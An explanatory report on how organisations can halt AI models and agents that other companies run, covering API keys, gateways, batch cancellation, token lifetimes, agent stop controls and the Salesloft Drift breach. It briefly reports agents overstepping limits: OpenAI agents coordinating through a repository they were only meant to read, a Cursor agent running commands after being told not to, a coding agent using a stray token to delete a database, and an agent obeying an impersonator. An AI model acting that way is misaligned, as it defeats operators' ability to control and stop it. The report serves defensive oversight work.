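# Can organisations stop the AI systems they license but do not control?

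## What it means to stop an AI system that another company runs

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence do not run it. They send requests to a model on another company's computers, buy office software with built-in AI functions, or hand tasks to vendor-hosted software that carries them out by itself. If the AI starts to do damage, the organisation has to find out whether it can end the damage, how fast, and with whose help. The answer depends on where the AI runs, which company controls each part, and what "stop" means, because people use the word for several different things.

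### The parties

Insurers, for example, rely heavily on outside companies for generative AI, either buying finished products or building on models that others have trained (EIOPA, 2026). EIOPA, the EU authority for insurance and pensions, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, though most are still trying it out.

A hypothetical insurer has adopted more AI than most. Its programmers have built a tool that sends medical reports to a language model to be summarised. Its website chatbot runs on a model that the insurer rents through a cloud company. Its customer records software recently gained a button that drafts replies to complaints. A vendor's system chases missing documents and schedules payouts. A small model that looks for suspicious claims runs on the insurer's own machines.

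In all five cases the insurer is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, whoever built or runs it. The *provider* is the company that develops a model or system and supplies it to others. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, and the legal wording is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. However, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" only for firms in the middle of the supply chain that adapt a model to some purpose, and would call the insurer a "user".

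The summary tool reaches its model through an *API*, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers. Each request carries an *access credential*, a key or token that lets software call a model or act on an account. The reply-drafting button is an *embedded AI feature*, an AI function inside software that the customer bought for another purpose. The company that sells the records software may well use a model made by another company, which would then be the insurer's *fourth party*, a supplier's supplier with which the insurer has no contract.

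The payout system is an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other systems through tools. Reed and colleagues describe the user of an agent as setting the goal, while the AI chooses the means, can recruit other AIs to help, and deals directly with outside systems, for instance by making payments. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a law article on how to interrupt AI, distinguishes the model inside an agent, which only produces output, from the software that acts on that output. If someone asks the model to send an email, it produces a request, and a separate, conventional program that has access to the email account sends the message. Whoever controls that program's permissions can revoke its credential, close its account or cut its connection, whatever the model produces. So a deployer that cannot control the model may still be able to stop the agent.

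### Five licensing arrangements

Under a direct API contract, the model runs on the provider's servers, and the program that calls it runs on the insurer's. The insurer can stop its own requests by switching off the program or revoking its credential. It cannot stop the model from serving other customers, but it rarely needs to for its own purposes. The provider can end the service for the insurer alone or for all its customers.

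When the insurer buys a model through a cloud company, there is another firm between it and the model's developer, and the controls vary by product. AWS rents out models through a service called Bedrock, and warns on its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page that it may suspend a customer's access to any model or to Bedrock itself. On Microsoft's Foundry, customers sign in and pay through their Azure accounts and the processing happens in Azure, but Anthropic operates the Claude models, according to both Microsoft and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. The insurer can cut off its own calls on either service, but to get anything beyond those calls stopped, it first has to know which company operates the model.

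The insurer can turn off an embedded feature itself only with whatever switch the vendor has put in the settings. The vendor's program calls the model with the vendor's credential, so the insurer has no key to revoke. If there is no switch, or it covers only part of the feature, the insurer can ask the vendor for help or stop using the records software altogether. The model company could cut off the vendor, but then all the vendor's other customers would lose the feature too.

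A vendor-hosted agent's model and program run outside the insurer's systems, and its queue of pending tasks may also be held outside them. The insurer controls the systems the agent works on, so it can revoke the agent's login to the claims database and the payment system without asking anyone. But it may not be able to see whether the agent is still running and attempting tasks.

The insurer has nearly full control over stopping the model only when it runs on the insurer's own servers. The insurer then has a copy of the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can end the process, delete the file or unplug the machine. The original developer usually cannot shut down that copy. This protects the insurer from a provider that withdraws the service, but it also means that nobody outside will step in if the insurer fails to notice a problem.

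### Four meanings of stopping

Suppose the payout agent starts approving claims it should refuse, and a manager says "stop it". The manager could mean that the system should stop accepting new requests, which is the easiest kind of stop to carry out. Revoking a credential or changing a setting usually achieves it, sometimes within seconds.

Ending *in-flight work* (requests, queued jobs and actions that have already started when the order to stop arrives) is harder. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but they do not show that the work has ended, because a remote queue had already accepted a message that a remote worker can still turn into a real transaction. Common technical standards allow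 this outcome. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to a comparison of stop controls in *Airlock* (2026).

The manager may also want the wrong payouts back, but no off-switch undoes payments already made. Zhu and Wang set out a method for proving that an agent's authority to act has ended, but it does not cover rollback, the reversal of what the agent did before then. Recovering the money is a job for the finance department, the bank and perhaps the lawyers.

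Or the manager may mean that the insurer should stop using the agent altogether. Withdrawing a system from the business requires a *fallback*, the manual process or substitute system that takes over. Refusing new requests can take a minute, but withdrawing a system can take months if a claims department has rearranged its work around it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a pause from withdrawal by giving every agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. The scheme also prevents people from confusing the end of an agent's permissions with the deletion of its records, which an investigator will want later. The AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, for keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and uses "recall" for disabling a system that deployers already have. Here withdrawal means the deployer's own decision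 to stop relying on the system.

### Six sites at which someone can halt an agent

Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent, and also studies how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and what the law requires.

| Site | Who typically controls it | Why a halt there is partial |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as it generates output | Model provider | The program may still carry out instructions that the model has already issued |
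| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry, use another tool or reroute the task |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, and not their operation |
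| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

The halts are partial mainly because the program and the model usually run on different firms' servers, and either can keep running after the other stops. If the provider stops the model halfway through a batch of claims, the payout program may still hold a list of approved payments and send them. If the insurer blocks the payment system instead, the program might email the finance team to ask for a manual transfer. Shutting down either firm's servers does not recall letters and payments already sent.

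The middle column describes a typical case, but control varies a good deal with the licensing arrangement. An insurer that built its own agent on a direct API controls the tool interfaces and the program's server, which is usually enough to stop the agent from starting anything new. If it runs the weights itself, it also controls the model and the model's servers. With a vendor-hosted agent, it controls only the interfaces to its own systems. With an embedded feature, it may control none of the six and have only the vendor's setting.

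The bottom two rows matter less to a deployer than to a government. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from the Georgetown research centre CSET, that each layer offers narrow and broad interventions. Someone could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, but broader interventions disrupt more unrelated work. An insurer with one faulty agent has no reason to intervene that broadly, and could not do so unless it owned the machines.

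The list is incomplete, as Perez acknowledges, and does not give an order in which to shut things down. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents under test coordinated through a shared software repository that they were only supposed to read. The repository was another place where someone could have cut them off, and it was not among the six.

### Halt time

A stop that works may still come late. *Halt time* is the time from the first harmful act to the last, and it is easiest to treat as a sum:

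halt time = detect + decide + carry out + take effect across the system + finish in-flight work

Suppose, with invented figures, that the payout agent goes wrong at six on a Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. The managers then argue for two hours about whether to stop it. An administrator needs five minutes to revoke the login, which is the most time a faster off-switch could save. The change takes ten minutes to reach every system, and payments already in the queue go out for another 40 minutes. The total is just under 66 hours, and detection accounts for about 96 per cent of it.

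The total time to stop a system can't be shorter than its slowest stage, however much the other stages improve. Once that stage is short enough, another becomes the slowest. If an alarm had caught the fault within a minute, the same stop would have taken just under three hours, and the two-hour argument would have been the longest stage. Adding up the stages assumes that each waits for the one before. In practice the last two often overlap, and then only the longer one counts towards the total. The total also doesn't measure harm, since a fast agent can do most of its damage in the first minute.

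*Agentic RDZ* (2026) reports response times from another field, radio spectrum management. It describes a system in which an AI agent detects interference, decides what to do, acts and checks the result. Over ten trials, the median times for those four stages added up to 73.74 seconds. The system also has a reflex that uses no AI reasoning and applies a protective action chosen in advance. Its designers allowed 200 milliseconds for this. Radio interference is far easier to recognise than a wrongly approved claim, so these figures do not apply to an insurer. Deciding on the response in advance might still work for an insurer, at least for faults that an alarm can identify.

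People most easily forget the stage in which the stop takes effect across the system. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested eight gateways, the checkpoints that allow or block an agent's tool calls. Two receivers each passed revocation notices on to four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation looked successful to the sender, but 112 of 225 calls went through. The result shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that a stop has taken effect, though the share of calls that got through follows from the test's layout and can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real deployments.

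Work still in progress can cause a similar error. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found cases in which a cancelled run still produced an effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. In those cases, an operator who measures only until the cancellation appears will record a halt time that is too short.

### Ability and authority

Being able to stop an AI system is different from having the right to stop it. Ji and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a stop and can execute it, and they note that this may not be the technology's developer or owner. *Halt authority* is the recognised right or duty of a person or body to order the stop. At the insurer, an administrator can revoke the agent's login but may have no mandate to suspend payouts on a Friday evening, while the claims director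 has that mandate but may not know that the login exists.

Older industries have had to decide in advance who can shut down a system. Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refinery employers to guarantee any employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The person who notices a hazard doesn't have to be the one who can act on it, as long as both know their roles.

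An agent that stops for anyone is no improvement. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger with no authority over an agent changed his display name to match its owner's and then gave it instructions. The agent followed them, shutting itself down, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges.

The gap between having the right to stop an agent and being able to stop it is often wider when another company runs the agent. The insurer may have a contractual right to demand that the vendor halt the agent, but no way to make that happen except by phoning the vendor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes letting the customer revoke the agent's legal authority directly. Other companies' systems would then refuse to deal with the agent, even if it kept running. They can refuse only after the revocation reaches them, so the legal stop is also delayed.

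## Cutting off a model reached through an API

The insurer's own programmers wrote the tool that summarises medical reports, so they can cut it off from its model at several points between the claims handler's screen and the provider's servers. Most of these cuts stop new requests within minutes, but they are much worse at stopping work the provider has already accepted. Some also fail to block requests made with a forgotten API key.

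### The path of a request

When a claims handler asks for a summary, the tool first checks a *feature flag*, a setting that turns a function on or off without new software. It then sends the report to a *model gateway*, a shared checkpoint for the organisation's requests to AI models, if the insurer has one. The gateway applies the insurer's rules, adds the provider's key and sends the request out through the firewall. The provider checks the key, along with any permissions and spending limits, and runs the model. The summary comes back the same way, and the tool saves it in the claims file.

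| Where the insurer cuts | What stops | What continues | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | New requests from one function | Other programs that use the model | Until the program next reads the setting |
| Gateway rule | New requests from every program behind the gateway | Programs with their own keys | Until every copy of the gateway has the rule |
| Network block | Traffic from the insurer's network to the provider | Contractors' servers, and jobs the provider has accepted | Usually seconds |
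| Spending limit | New requests, once the provider has counted the cost | Requests in progress | Often minutes |
| Key revocation | New requests with that key | Requests with any other key | Seconds to 23 minutes in tests at Google |
| Cloud permission | New requests from one account or role | Other accounts and roles | Until the change reaches all the cloud company's servers |

Switching the model off with a feature flag causes the least disruption, but this is possible only if the programmers built one. If the program reads its settings only at startup, the change will not take effect until someone restarts it.

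A gateway covers much more. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes PayPal's, which serves more than 12,000 developers and over 100 models. According to the paper, an organisation without a gateway ends up with long-lived keys spread through its applications and no central place to revoke them. At PayPal, programs present an internal credential and never receive the provider's key. The person in charge of a business unit's AI settings can switch off a model for the unit's own staff without waiting for approval. PayPal controls its business applications separately, through a register.

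A new rule takes effect on each copy of PayPal's gateway only when that copy loads it. The copies check for new rules periodically, and one that fails to load a new rule keeps applying the last version that worked. An administrator could therefore save a stop that some copies never apply. PayPal's engineers addressed this by reporting the saved version and the enforced version separately. They also designed the gateway so that voice calls of up to 30 minutes continue through a software update. This avoids cutting customers off, but it also means that a routine restart won't end a call in which the AI is misbehaving.

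A gateway can also act without waiting for a person. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test on Google Cloud in which an intruder logged in to a decoy server, and the resulting alert made the gateway revoke the intruder's access. The gateway refused the intruder's otherwise valid token within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. The test was run only once, and its alarm was unusually clear because honest users have no reason to log in to a decoy. A bad summary of a medical report would be harder to detect because it looks much like a good one.

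A block at the insurer's firewall cannot stop someone from using a copied key elsewhere. For that, the insurer needs a restriction at the provider's end. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, reports that OpenAI lets enterprise customers list the addresses from which it will accept their requests. It also describes similar controls on cloud platforms, where AWS restricts access to its Bedrock models by account and role, and Google by project and resource. Removing a role's permission cuts off every program that uses the role, including any that were working properly.

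Spending limits make poor emergency stops because they are built to control bills. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* page warns that a cap does not take effect instantly and that requests in progress run to completion. The cap also lifts automatically at the start of the next month, so a model stopped on 30 November would be running again on 1 December. For the Gemini API, billing data can arrive about ten minutes late, and batches and agent sessions can overrun a project's cap, according to Google's *Billing* page. A prepaid balance of zero stops every key in every project on the account, unless the customer has switched on automatic top-ups. Cancelling the billing plan is even slower with OpenAI, which lets customers who pay after use keep their API access until the end of the calendar month.

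### How dead is a deleted key?

OpenAI tells customers that deleted keys cannot be used, as does Google on its deletion screen. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, tested Google's claim for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and went on sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5 per cent in another. Because each deletion reached Google's servers at different times, a single rejected test call doesn't prove that a key has stopped working.

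The delay depends on the type of key. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute, and its service-account keys, which identify a program, in about five seconds. Leon also cites a four-second delay at AWS, which was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted key. Google declined to fix the slow keys, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may have shrunk since. Even a few seconds matter if a thief has the key, but 16 minutes makes little difference to an insurer with a faulty summary tool, because the fault may already have gone unnoticed for a weekend.

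Usage figures do little to confirm that a key has stopped working. Leon found that Google's console groups rejected requests from all of a project's deleted keys under one label, which makes it hard to tell which key someone is still trying to use. In *Open ai charged me after deleting*, a customer posting as erenakkus saw usage from a key after revoking it. A forum reply put this down to late reporting of requests made before the revocation.

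Some revocations are also permanent. Oracle's *Revoking an API Key* page warns that nobody can restore a revoked key on its cloud service, and every application that used it needs a different one. Google lets customers restore deleted keys. Revocation is the right response to a stolen key, but if the model produces a run of bad summaries, a flag or a gateway rule is easier to reverse.

### Requests and batches already under way

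Requests that the provider has already accepted may have to be cancelled separately. In an ordinary request, the program keeps a connection open while it waits for the answer, and OpenAI says that closing the connection cancels the request. OpenAI also has a *background mode* for long jobs, in which the program submits the request and checks back later for the answer. These jobs continue if the connection drops, so a firewall block doesn't stop them. To stop one, the program has to send a cancellation with the job's ID, which it can do only if it saved the ID.

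Cancelling a job may not work either. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, Jha (2025) describes cancelling a background job on Microsoft's Azure within a second of starting it. The job's status changed to "cancelled", but a few minutes later it was "completed" and the full answer was available. A volunteer moderator replied that cancellation is only "best effort", and advised customers to keep their own list of cancelled jobs and discard any answers that still arrive. This is one report from July 2025, and Microsoft may have changed the service since, but the advice is easy to follow and would work with any provider.

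*Batches* are larger than single requests and easier to forget. A batch is a set of requests that the customer submits together and the provider processes on its own schedule, often within 24 hours. A cancelled batch can remain in the "cancelling" state for up to ten minutes, according to OpenAI's *Cancel batch* page, and the customer can still download any completed results. Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch* page warns that requests the system cannot interrupt may still finish, so cancelling a batch may not stop any of its requests.

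Buying through a cloud company can add another delay. DigitalOcean rejects a request to cancel a batch job until it has passed the job to the upstream provider, because before then the provider has no job to cancel, according to its *pydo.batches.cancel()* (2026) page. A customer who notices a mistake right after submitting a job therefore has to wait and try again. Google Cloud's *Cancel a batch prediction job* page also describes a cancellation command, but a developer using Google's Gemini API in August 2025 reported, in *Gemini Batch Task cannot be deleted/cancelled*, that attempts to cancel or delete a batch returned an error.

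Cancelling a batch requires a valid key. An administrator who deletes the key first may lock the insurer out of its own queue while the provider keeps processing it. At Anthropic, a second key from the same workspace could solve this, since every batch created in a workspace is visible to requests from that workspace, according to Anthropic's *Batch processing* page. Cancelling the batches before deleting the key is still simpler.

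### How requests get round a cut

Programmers create keys for tests, demonstrations and overnight jobs, and then change teams or leave. The insurer can look for these forgotten keys before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's audit log records when keys are created or updated. In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026"*, a forum thread on Google's plan to block unrestricted keys, one developer points to a Google tool that lists all of an organisation's unrestricted keys. Anthropic also has an error code for keys in its Claude Code workspace whose creator is no longer a member. This blocks some forgotten keys automatically, but it could also break a program that people expected to keep running after its creator left.

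If a contractor's key belongs to the contractor's own account, the insurer can't delete it and may not know it exists. But the insurer can stop sending the contractor medical reports, which leaves the contractor's program with no new reports to process, whichever key it uses.

*Failover* is the automatic switch to another model or region when the first one fails. It can undo a stop even when it works as designed, because the program may treat a deliberate block as an outage. A replacement model will probably repeat the fault if it lies in the insurer's own instructions, and switching regions may reach the same faulty model again.

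Whether a cut triggers failover depends on the error it produces. Sasidharan and colleagues describe PayPal's gateway, which retries once at another endpoint, and only after a failed connection or a "service unavailable" reply. It passes other errors back to the program. Under that policy, a provider's rejection of a deleted key would not trigger failover, but a firewall block between the gateway and the provider might, because it looks like a failed connection. A deployer should test its cuts with failover turned on.

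If the insurer uses another company's gateway, it also may not know which model is answering. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes how such gateways may send requests to a cheaper model than the one they advertise. A malicious or misconfigured gateway can also hide a failover behind a normal-looking reply, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026). The insurer could therefore block a model by name and still receive its output.

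Blocking requests to the model, at any point along their path, also leaves its old outputs in place. Summaries stay in claims files, and people keep using them to make decisions. Anthropic keeps batch results available for 29 days after the batch is created, so a program that collects them on a schedule could import faulty summaries weeks after the model was stopped.

### A claims assistant with three keys

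Suppose the summary tool has grown into a busy claims assistant. The figures that follow are illustrative. The main program sends 40 requests a minute, a contractor's program sends 10, and a test script that a former employee left running sends 2. At nine o'clock the provider updates the model, and the summaries start to leave out previous injuries. At the same moment, a batch job starts processing 14,000 older reports at 100 a minute.

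Someone notices after 60 minutes, and a manager orders a stop 20 minutes after that. By then the three programs have produced 52 × 80 = 4,160 faulty summaries, and 6,000 reports are still waiting in the batch.

With a central gateway, all three programs depend on one rule. An administrator takes two minutes to change it, and the change takes another minute to reach every copy of the gateway. Each request takes half a minute to finish, so the last live summary arrives 3.5 minutes after the order:

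live outputs after the order = 52 × 3.5 = 182

The gateway can't recall the batch because the provider already has it. The administrator needs five minutes to find and cancel it, and the provider takes the full ten minutes that OpenAI allows. If the batch runs at full speed for those 15 minutes, it produces another 100 × 15 = 1,500 summaries. The total after the order is 1,682 summaries, and the halt time is 60 + 20 + 15 = 95 minutes.

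Without a gateway, each program has its own provider key. Staff delete the main key after 5 minutes, reach the contractor after 90, and find the test script's key after 240. Each deletion takes a minute to work, and the last requests take half a minute to finish:

main program = 40 × 6.5 = 260

contractor = 10 × 91.5 = 915

test script = 2 × 241.5 = 483

Including the same 1,500 from the batch, the insurer gets 3,158 faulty summaries after the order. The halt time is 60 + 20 + 241.5 minutes, or about 5 hours and 20 minutes, and the program that sends the fewest requests takes the longest to stop.

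| Variation | Halt time | Outputs after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway covers all three programs | 1 h 35 min | 1,682 |
| Gateway, but nobody cancels the batch | 2 h 20 min | 6,182 |
| Gateway, but the test script bypasses it with its own key | 5 h 22 min | 2,158 |
| No gateway | 5 h 22 min | 3,158 |
| No gateway, and deleted keys last 16 minutes | 5 h 37 min | 3,938 |

The last row uses the median delay Leon measured for Google's older keys and assumes that every request during the delay succeeds. Since many of Leon's requests failed, the true number would be lower. Slow deletion still matters less in this example than the time staff spend looking for keys. The gateway helps mainly because the insurer found its keys in advance, and a single key outside the gateway brings back the whole five hours.

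When there is a gateway, the batch produces most of the outputs after the order, but it is also the easiest part to make harmless. Its results come back together in a file once it closes, and the insurer can turn off the program that imports this file without the provider's help. None of the batch's 9,500 summaries then reaches a claims file, including the 8,000 produced before the order. The last harmful act is then the final live summary, and the halt time falls to 83.5 minutes.

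### What the deployer cannot change

After the stop, the insurer still has a model that leaves out previous injuries. The insurer may be able to fix this by rewriting its instructions to the model, but it can't alter the model itself or reverse the provider's update.

*Version pinning* can protect an organisation from some updates. A program names a model in each request. Some names refer to the newest version, so the program gets a different model when the provider releases another one. A pinned name refers to one fixed version. If the claims assistant had used a pinned name, the insurer could have tested the new version on old reports before switching, and gone back if the summaries got worse.

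The insurer can go back to an old version only while the provider still offers it. Ansari notes that OpenAI announces retirements in advance, by email and on a public page, so customers have time to move but cannot refuse. Pinning a version also does not cover the filters and enforcement systems that providers run around their models. Ansari calls Anthropic's server-side enforcement "opaque", so a customer could see different behaviour from a version that has not changed. The insurer's own gateway can undermine a pin as well. PayPal's gateway lets staff change the company or region behind a model's name without touching the applications that use it, which is convenient but can make it harder to tell exactly which model produced a summary.

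A pinned version may also have had the fault from the start. Other insurers may then be getting the same incomplete summaries, which this insurer cannot stop by changing its own keys, gateway or budget. Feldgoise and colleagues advise anyone ordering a shutdown to find out who owns the relevant control and how to contact them. When the fault is in the model itself, the provider owns that control, so the insurer can only report the problem and wait for the provider to act.

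## Stopping an agent that is already working

The insurer's payout agent is harder to stop than its website chatbot, which produces text when a customer types something and otherwise does nothing. The agent has logins to the claims database and the payment system, and it starts by itself when a new claim arrives. It can pass part of a job to another program, which may carry on after the agent has stopped. It also leaves changes behind, such as letters in the post and claims marked as settled.

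People who want to stop an agent usually lack the means more than the right. Perez looked at past incidents that could have been stopped but weren't. The missing element was mostly technical in incidents involving agents, and mostly legal or institutional in those involving informational and economic harms.

The insurer can try to stop the agent in five ways. It can press the agent's stop button, disable the trigger that starts it, disable the account it logs in with, revoke its tokens, or block it at the systems it works on. These range from the stop button, which depends most on the vendor, to the block at the insurer's own systems, which depends least.

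### Stop controls in 30 products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 widely used agents, using information available up to 31 December 2025. The 30 were 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the workflow tool n8n. The published totals do not place the other six in either group.

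The lack of a documented stop control is weak evidence that a product has none. The researchers read manuals and tried demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behave. They gave every developer four weeks to send corrections, but only four developers sent substantive comments. Any of the four products with no documented stop control may have had one anyway, or gained one in the eleven months since. A customer can check by starting a harmless task in the current version and trying to stop it.

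On some business platforms, the customer's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. If the insurer ran ten agents on such a platform, stopping the payout agent would also stop nine that were working properly, so a manager with mild doubts would have good reason to wait.

Users of five of the 30 products, including the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily step in until the agent had finished. Watching an agent can also be difficult, because twelve of the products either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached their limit.

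### Cancelling a task

Typing "stop" into a chat is different from pressing a stop button, because the typed words reach the model as more text and the model may carry on regardless. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the software founder Jer Crane describes a December 2025 incident in which a user of the coding agent Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly blamed a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

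A proper stop button works on the program that calls the model. That program can stop calling the model at once, but other companies' computers may already be working on tasks the agent requested. The program has to send each of them a cancellation request, and the common standards let the receiver decline it.

The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, has one set of rules for short requests and another for long jobs. For short requests, *Cancellation* (2026), a page from the protocol's July 2026 revision, recommends that a tool's server stop the work and free its resources when it receives a cancellation notice. The server may ignore the notice if the work is already complete or "the request cannot be cancelled". Over a web connection, the agent's program cancels by closing the connection, which the server must treat as a cancellation.

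Long jobs in the Model Context Protocol work much like OpenAI's background mode. The server returns a task ID immediately, and the agent's program has to send a separate cancel message with that ID. The protocol's *Tasks* page requires the server only to acknowledge the message. The task's status may still be "working" afterwards, and may later change to "completed". The program doesn't have to check, and may delete its own records of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. This keeps ordinary software tidy, but in an emergency the operator should keep the ID and continue checking until the task reaches a final status.

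The ID also matters because the July revision removed the command for listing tasks, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains in its account of the changes. An operator who has lost the IDs can no longer use the protocol to find out which tasks are still running on the server. Programs therefore need to save each ID somewhere that survives a crash, as the protocol recommends.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a standard that lets agents from different vendors assign each other tasks. The payout agent might use it to ask a repair firm's agent for an estimate. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the receiving agent will try to cancel a task on request but may not succeed. It can reply with an error if the task can no longer be cancelled. A2A also has a command for listing tasks, which the insurer could use to find estimates still in progress. The command shows only the tasks that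 the caller's login entitles it to see, so the insurer should use it before disabling that login.

Google's version of A2A offers even less certainty. Google Cloud's *Method* page for the cancel command says that the caller should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. The caller could not tell from a lack of updates whether the work had ended or was continuing. Under a third standard, the Agent Client Protocol, a receiver that doesn't cancel sends its normal answer.

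There are good reasons to let the receiving program decline a request to stop. A bank can't recall half a payment, and a database that abandons a change midway may end up in a worse state than if it had finished. But this means the stop button on the insurer's screen is binding only on the vendor's own program, and programs run by anyone else can decline.

### Triggers and accounts

If someone stops the current run but leaves the trigger on, the next claim will start another run. Staufer and colleagues found six products whose agents can start on an event, such as a new email or a change in a database, and then work with no human involvement. The six include n8n and IBM's watsonx, which are also among the four products with no documented stop option. HubSpot's Breeze agents ask for a person's approval by default, but those with automatic triggers can work in the background without it.

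The insurer can often disable a trigger without the vendor's help. If the agent watches a mailbox, for example, the insurer can redirect the mail. However, an agent may have several triggers, such as a mailbox, a nightly schedule and a request from another agent, and disabling one leaves the others active. Disabling a trigger also does not stop runs that have already started. When the insurer turns the trigger back on, the agent may work through everything that arrived in the meantime, so someone should check the backlog first.

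Disabling the agent's account goes further, because it blocks the agent from everything it reaches through that account. This works best if the agent has its own account. If it uses an employee's, disabling the account locks out the employee too, and nobody will be able to tell from the logs which of the two did what. Disabling the account also doesn't block access the agent gets through other credentials. In April 2026, as Crane describes in the same post, a coding agent found an unrelated token in a file and used it to delete a company's database. Disabling the agent's own account would not have affected that token.

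### How long a token outlives the order

Many services give a program two kinds of token when it logs in. The program sends the *access token* with every request, and this token expires after a set time. It uses the *refresh token* to get new access tokens without logging in again. If an administrator disables the account and revokes the refresh token, the agent cannot get any more access tokens, but the one it already has may keep working until it expires. This depends on the system that receives the token. Some systems check each token with the issuer, while others check only its signature and expiry date, which is faster but does not detect the revocation.

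The number of actions an agent can still take is then easy to work out:

actions after the order = actions per minute × minutes of token life remaining

Suppose the payout agent takes 12 actions a minute and its access tokens last an hour, though the insurer would have to check its identity system for the real token lifetime. Ten minutes after the agent last got an access token, an administrator disables the account and revokes the refresh token. The access token works for another 50 minutes, so the agent can take 12 × 50 = 600 more actions.

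| Situation | Minutes of access left | Actions after the order |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system checks every token with the issuer | 0 | 0 |
| Staff block the agent at the payment system after 5 minutes | 5 | 60 |
| Tokens last 10 minutes, and the current one has 8 left | 8 | 96 |
| Tokens last an hour, and the current one has 50 minutes left | 50 | 600 |
| The same, but nobody revokes the refresh token for 15 hours | 950 | 11,400 |

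The first row is a best case because revocations also take time to spread. The last row shows what happens if an administrator revokes only the access token, or no token at all, and leaves for the night. The agent keeps renewing its access for 900 minutes and then has 50 minutes left on its final token.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the number of actions the agent can take before its access expires. However, the agent has to renew them more often, and it stops working whenever the identity system is down. Blocking the agent at the payment system is better, because that system can refuse the agent's requests even if its token has not expired.

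In an emergency, the insurer would therefore do better to use the levers in a different order. Blocking the payment system first protects the money and needs nobody's help. Staff can then turn off the triggers and cancel outstanding tasks while the agent's logins still work, before disabling the account and revoking its tokens. Blocking a tool mid-job can leave the job half done, for instance with a claim marked as paid when no money has gone out, so somebody will have to compare the two systems afterwards.

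### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift was an AI chat agent that the software company Salesloft hosted for its customers. Many of them had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held the access tokens for those connections. In August 2025 thieves stole the tokens. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The agent had not malfunctioned, but its customers had the same problem the insurer would have with a faulty payout agent, because someone had to cut off access that another company's system held.

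The main account is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). It gives the dates of the theft and of the first two times access was cut off. Customers' statements supply the remaining details.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 to 18 August | Thieves copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
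| 9 August | They also use Drift's email tokens to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Cloudflare and Workday, two of the customers, learn of the problem |
| 26 August | Salesloft discloses the incident publicly |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of email tokens, and revokes them |
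| 2 September | Salesloft announces that it will take Drift offline for everyone |

The supplier and the platform made the most important revocation, which covered every customer at once, including those that did not know anything was wrong. Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, heard about it three days later. The Record reported that Cloudflare dated the theft of its own data to 12 to 17 August, so the thieves had finished with Cloudflare three days before the revocation.

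The cut also missed the tokens that Drift held for customers' email, which were separate from those for Salesforce. Google revoked the email tokens only after its finding of 28 August, eight days after the first revocation. Salesloft had initially indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. A customer that relied on this would have left its email tokens in place.

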